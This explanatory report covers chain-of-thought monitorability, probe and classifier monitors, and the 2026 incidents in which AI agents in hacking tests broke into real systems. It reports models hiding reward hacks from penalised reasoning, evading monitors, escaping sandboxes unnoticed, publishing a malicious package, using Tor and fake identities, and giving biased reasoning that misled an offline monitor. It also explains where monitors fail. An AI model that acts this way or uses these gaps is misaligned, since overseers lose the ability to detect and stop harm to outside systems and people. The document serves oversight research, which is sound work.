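A model's chain of thought is already in words. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. For a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input to the next step. The answer then depends partly on the text, which gives some reason to trust the text as a record of how the model reached that answer.

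*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people often treat as one. A reasoning step is faithful if the model's activations encode its content and that content helps cause the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a given monitor that reads the reasoning or the answer detects it in new cases better than a simple baseline does. Reasoning can be faithful but too technical for the monitor to follow. It can also leave out the real cause of the answer and still help the monitor, if it contains a phrase that reliably appears before the model misbehaves.

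In 2025 Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models' chains of thought were faithful by asking the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have included the hint. The models often didn't mention it.

A model can use a hint that simply gives the answer with almost no reasoning. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* (July 2026) reports that eleven models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but had to write out the computation when a hint required it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a similar result from the MonitorBench benchmark, where monitoring worked less well when a cue mainly affected the final response than when the reasoning before it was also affected. The best argument for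 reading a model's reasoning is that misbehaviour that takes a lot of thought should leave a trace there, even if the model doesn't report everything that influenced it.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI had one model read the reasoning of another during training on programming tasks and flag reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. The reasoning often stated the plan openly, so a monitor that read it caught more reward hacking than a monitor that saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that it may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

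*Monitoring Monitorability*, a later OpenAI paper, found across a broad set of tests that reading the chain of thought still worked better than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Its score multiplies recall by the share of good cases left unflagged. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and leaves 90% of good ones unflagged scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0.25.

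Two case studies by Li and colleagues show how much the properties can differ. In the first, a jury of three language models judged other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For one of the three models under study, it picked the right label for 42% of the analyses, whereas always choosing the most common label would have been right for 53%. Across all three models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two people who labelled the same analyses agreed with each other moderately well, so it was possible to judge them. The jury's failure as a monitor is little evidence about whether the reasoning was faithful.

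In the second test, a monitor correctly picked out the cases where a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the test gave no evidence that the reasoning had helped the monitor.

Li and colleagues conclude that anyone who relies on a chain of thought should state which property they tested. Monitorability matters more for catching misbehaviour as it happens, because a monitor needs only some reliable sign of trouble. A chain of thought that the monitor doesn't flag is reassuring only if the monitor has shown high recall on similar misbehaviour.

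### What models can do without writing it down

The argument that difficult misbehaviour leaves a trace depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. AISI tracked this in its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

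The biggest change is in mathematics. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different method and gives a rougher estimate. It estimates that the tasks Astra completes with a 50% success rate without written reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long, though the figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

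It would be unwise to assume that a plan a person could work out in a few minutes must appear in Astra's reasoning, although planning a deception differs from solving a maths problem and nobody has measured it in the same units.

Models have also become better at controlling what they write. In March 2026 OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to do so. The news site Forkast reports that the score for this ability rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. But *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model, and that nobody knew because the test didn't exist when it came out. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content when told to, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

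OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra includes less incriminating information in its reasoning than Sol did and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It also found Astra better aligned than Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports from the system card that Astra was less monitorable at most output lengths, so shorter output does not fully explain the decline. In one test, simply telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to a passage of the card in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

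Ordinary progress is part of what makes a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without writing out their steps when the base model predicts text better, and that some architecture changes add to this effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also increase a model's control over its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues expect this kind of monitoring to become harder as models become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence that better text prediction is linked to better unwritten reasoning.

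Training that acts on the reasoning itself does more avoidable damage. Cheng cites an experiment from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which a small training run put pressure on the chain of thought. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the reward, the use of these words stayed roughly constant. This supports Baker's warning with evidence from a different company's model.

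Training can also make a model's reasoning more useful for monitoring. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their own output, without using a monitor or labelled examples. Monitorability improved in all three model organisms whose reasoning they or others had first made less useful for monitoring. It is less clear how much this would help with a model that can finish the relevant computation before it writes anything.

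If a monitor can't rely on a model's reasoning, it has to rely on the model's actions. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only what they did. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

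Outsiders can't easily follow these trends. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five things for developers to report: whether outsiders can see the reasoning, whether it is readable, whether it is faithful, how much harm gets past the monitor, and how much reading the reasoning helps beyond watching actions. By mid-October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each reported some of these, but not all five.

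### Testing an explanation by changing something

A convincing explanation can fit an answer without describing what caused it. In the study of security flaws, Li and colleagues used probes on a model's activations to predict whether its reasoning included a given step, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98. But classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the probe results didn't show that the model used the step to reach its answer.

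To test that, the researchers found the direction in the activations that tracked whether the model had identified a vulnerability, and held the activations constant along it while the model answered 59 questions. The model changed its verdict on 15 of them. When they did the same with five random directions, between 5 and 11 verdicts changed. The chosen direction probably did matter, but much of the effect may have come from disturbing the network in any direction. Without the random directions for comparison, an overseer would have been far too confident that the chosen direction explained the changes.

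Negative results need equally careful interpretation. In the study of hints, seven analyses revealed no compact mechanism behind the changed answers. Li and colleagues point out that a mechanism may still exist, perhaps spread widely across the network.

For the Bird Labs recommendation, the overseer can change "business customer" to "free user" and run the model again. If the score drops from 10 to 2, the recommendation depended on who was asking, whatever reason the model gave. This test doesn't require explaining the rest of the model, but the result applies only to this conversation and this change. The same model might favour Bird Labs for some other reason in the next conversation. The rerun can also mislead, because a model might treat an edited conversation as a test, and AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

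## Monitors in use and recorded incidents

A developer can't rerun every conversation with its details changed, so a monitor for live traffic must use little enough compute to run on all of it. Many such monitors look for users who want help with something dangerous. Monitors that look for misbehaviour by agents themselves are newer, and the incidents of 2026 are the best evidence of how well they work.

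### Probes on requests to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations as it processes a prompt and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. If a probe's score passes a threshold, the system can intervene instead of letting the model answer. The probes don't examine what Gemini writes, so they can't catch Gemini itself misbehaving. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini.

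Long prompts were the main difficulty. A prompt of about a million tokens might hold several code repositories and one harmful request. A standard linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose each harmful token scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any average above 0. A 200-token prompt with 100 harmful tokens averages 4.5 and is flagged, but the probe misses the same request in a million-token prompt, where the average is about −1.

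Using the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution, but a harmless prompt of a million tokens then has a million chances to trigger a false alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues took weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and used the highest:

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
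| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Probe using 10-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

They trained these three probes only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much in their experiments.

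The window probe did much worse on attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose, missing 42% of them. Flash missed 21%. Both often flagged legitimate security questions that resemble attacks.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model Flash. This gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. A cascade of this kind could outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

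### Monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, are language models trained on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. One checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. If either one flags the text, the system blocks the request or stops the answer. On real traffic, the system refused an extra 0.38% of requests and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

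Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described the successor in 2026. It evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless in isolation. Classifiers that need little computation, including probes, screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange in full.

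Anthropic also monitors agents' actions. Its coding tool, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a classifier checks each proposed action before it takes effect, unless a rule already allows the action. If the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the tool prompts the user to decide whether to go ahead. For its own tests and training runs, Anthropic has recently added monitors that halt a run if a model probes the limits of its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

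Hollinsworth and colleagues note that OpenAI monitors both actions and chain of thought. The monitoring therefore depends partly on the model's reasoning staying informative. GPT-6 Astra can already sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

### When bad steps are rare

A monitor with good test results can still produce mostly false alarms. In the test of two models that made the same denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest answers. Suppose a monitor had the same error rates on a different task, checking the steps of working agents, and one step in 10,000 were bad. A million steps would include 100 bad ones, and the monitor would flag 94 of them. It would also flag 3% of the 999,900 good steps, or 29,997, so only about one flag in 320 would mark a bad step.

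Now suppose that a language model re-examines every step the probe flags. In this invented example, it catches 90% of the bad steps it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, and its errors are unrelated to the probe's:

| Check on a million steps | Bad steps flagged | Good steps flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 94 | 29,997 | 1 in 320 |
| Language model alone | 90 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
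| Probe, then language model | 85 | 300 | 1 in 4.5 |

With both checks, people have about 385 flags to review instead of 30,091, and the language model reads only 3% of the steps. However, the overseer catches 85 bad steps instead of 94.

Adding the language model helps less if it tends to flag the same innocent steps as the probe. If it wrongly keeps 20% of the innocent steps that the probe flagged, about 6,000 false alarms remain and only one flag in 72 is real. An overseer should therefore measure the language model's errors on steps that the probe has flagged, not on ordinary steps.

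Long runs make false alarms more likely. With a false positive rate of 3% per step, an innocent run of 100 steps has a 95% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. That is a serious problem for a system that ends the session after a single flag. But a long attack gives the monitor more chances to catch it. A monitor that catches only 10% of bad steps would miss every step of a 50-step attack just 0.5% of the time, again assuming independence. In practice, whatever causes an error on one step may well cause another on the next.

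### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which models had gained access to real outside systems, and a fourth in August. Each test was a fictional hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had made it available.

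The most serious incident involved Mythos 5. The model reached the internet at action 30, had decided by action 69 to upload a malicious software package, and published it around action 1,400 on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to look for malicious code. One leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

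PyPI removed the package without needing Anthropic's transcript, so a check on the package alone could probably have caught the misbehaviour, but the removal came too late to protect the credentials. The model took more than 1,300 actions between the decision and the upload, during which a monitor inside the test could have stopped the run.

In another incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. The exercise called for hacking, so an overseer who saw only the commands would also have needed to know who owned the target to recognise the problem. But the exercise should have had no internet access, so a much simpler check, stopping it at any connection to a public address, would probably have worked.

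An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It broke into an outside system and stopped attacking when it realised its mistake. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5% of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems after its assigned target became unreachable. It had tried to abandon the task when it lost access to the target, and it tried to abandon it seven more times later. Anyone following the run would have had an obvious reason to step in.

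### Reasoning that misleads a monitor

Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its cyber classifiers, which end a session after a single flagged turn, would have stopped all three. They flagged each one within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When they scored only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns, many before the model had reached the internet. They detect hacking in general, so they can't distinguish an authorised exercise from an attack on a stranger. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag too much.

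The results for two other monitors differed more between incidents. The offline monitor reads transcripts after the fact and looks mainly for sabotage:

| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have denied | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and the malicious package | 66% | flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | 55% | flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
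| Unreleased research model | 7% | flagged the incident after the model wrote about the harm |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's chain of thought kept describing the internet as a simulation and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

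The monitor reacted to the research model's incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm. It is hard to tell from the actions alone that anyone was harmed. An overseer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises a flag. This would probably have caught both incidents, but it would also raise more false alarms.

Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But Anthropic designed them to detect sandbox escapes, so this result doesn't show how well they would catch other kinds of misbehaviour.

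### Asking the model about its own actions

An overseer can also pause an agent and ask whether its next step might hurt someone. Anthropic tried this at many points in the Mythos 5 transcript. Shortly after the model decided to upload the malicious package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it uploaded the package, it almost never acknowledged this. The check would have worked best soon after the decision, more than 1,000 actions before the upload.

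Mythos 5 was much better at recognising the real internet without the task's history. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the output of each command from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such signs in only 1% of actions. This suggests that a fresh copy judging one step could be a better monitor than the agent itself, provided the overseer tells it which systems the task covers.

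AISI's replays of the GitHub attack point to a similar gap. Järviniemi and colleagues report that it took about four added pieces of information, on average, before most of Mythos 5's answers described the attack as harmful and outside the task, but the model still attacked. With all 16 pieces of information and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. In these replays, an overseer could often have caught the attack by asking separately whether it was harmful and outside the task, and stopping the agent if the answer was yes.

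Such a check can fail if the model gives a bad reason for thinking nobody is at risk. The maintainer's repository contained a file of instructions for Claude, and Mythos 5 often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and all the ones they found in the answers supported the view that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

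Waiting for a model to mention possible harm unprompted would be even less reliable. In AISI's tests, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. A monitor that looked only for such reasoning would have missed at least 43% of each model's attacks.

### The code change on GitHub

Like the maintainer's refusal, the network alert that led AISI to stop its runs required no knowledge of Mythos 5. It flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. If it had not needed Tor, the alert might have come later or not at all.

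A check on the code change was enough to stop that attack, but some other behaviour was spread over several runs. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. An overseer who looked only at a later agent logging in to an existing account might have seen nothing wrong.

Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident on 23 October. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe, citing the fake identities the model used to submit the code. In the four earlier incidents, by contrast, Anthropic had found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence of its actions.

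AISI also tested how widespread such behaviour is by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 did not try, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account. Its reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models mentioned this far more often, so their attack rates may be lower partly because they recognised the test. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the results of its commands as fabricated.

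### Missing monitors and missing explanations

In all five incidents, simple safeguards were missing. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose but had no monitor designed to watch the exercise as it ran. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm even if a model behaves unexpectedly. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that cost is a likely reason developers hadn't already applied powerful monitors to these agents.

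A lack of understanding seems to have hindered predicting the incidents more than catching them. Anthropic's checks before release didn't reveal misbehaviour this severe, and the company had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It still hasn't found a single cause, though it thinks it made a mistake by dropping some training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. Knowing this in advance might have prevented the misbehaviour, but blocking the upload with a monitor didn't require it.

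This conclusion is inferred from attacks whose harm was visible in the actions. It doesn't extend to a model that gives a sound-looking recommendation for a bad reason, since none of these incidents tested that case.

### What the records leave out

The number of incidents found doesn't give the monitors' recall, because nobody knows how many incidents the monitors missed. The break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which staff found while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In the wider search that followed, Anthropic filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million selected. That search wasn't designed to find misbehaviour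 that didn't involve the internet.

A developer's first account may also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased and regretted relying so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. Outside researchers could not have corrected the July account without the transcripts. Anthropic has since released the Mythos 5 transcript.

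Developers also influence what outsiders can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For the four break-ins, METR has a broader agreement that covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.
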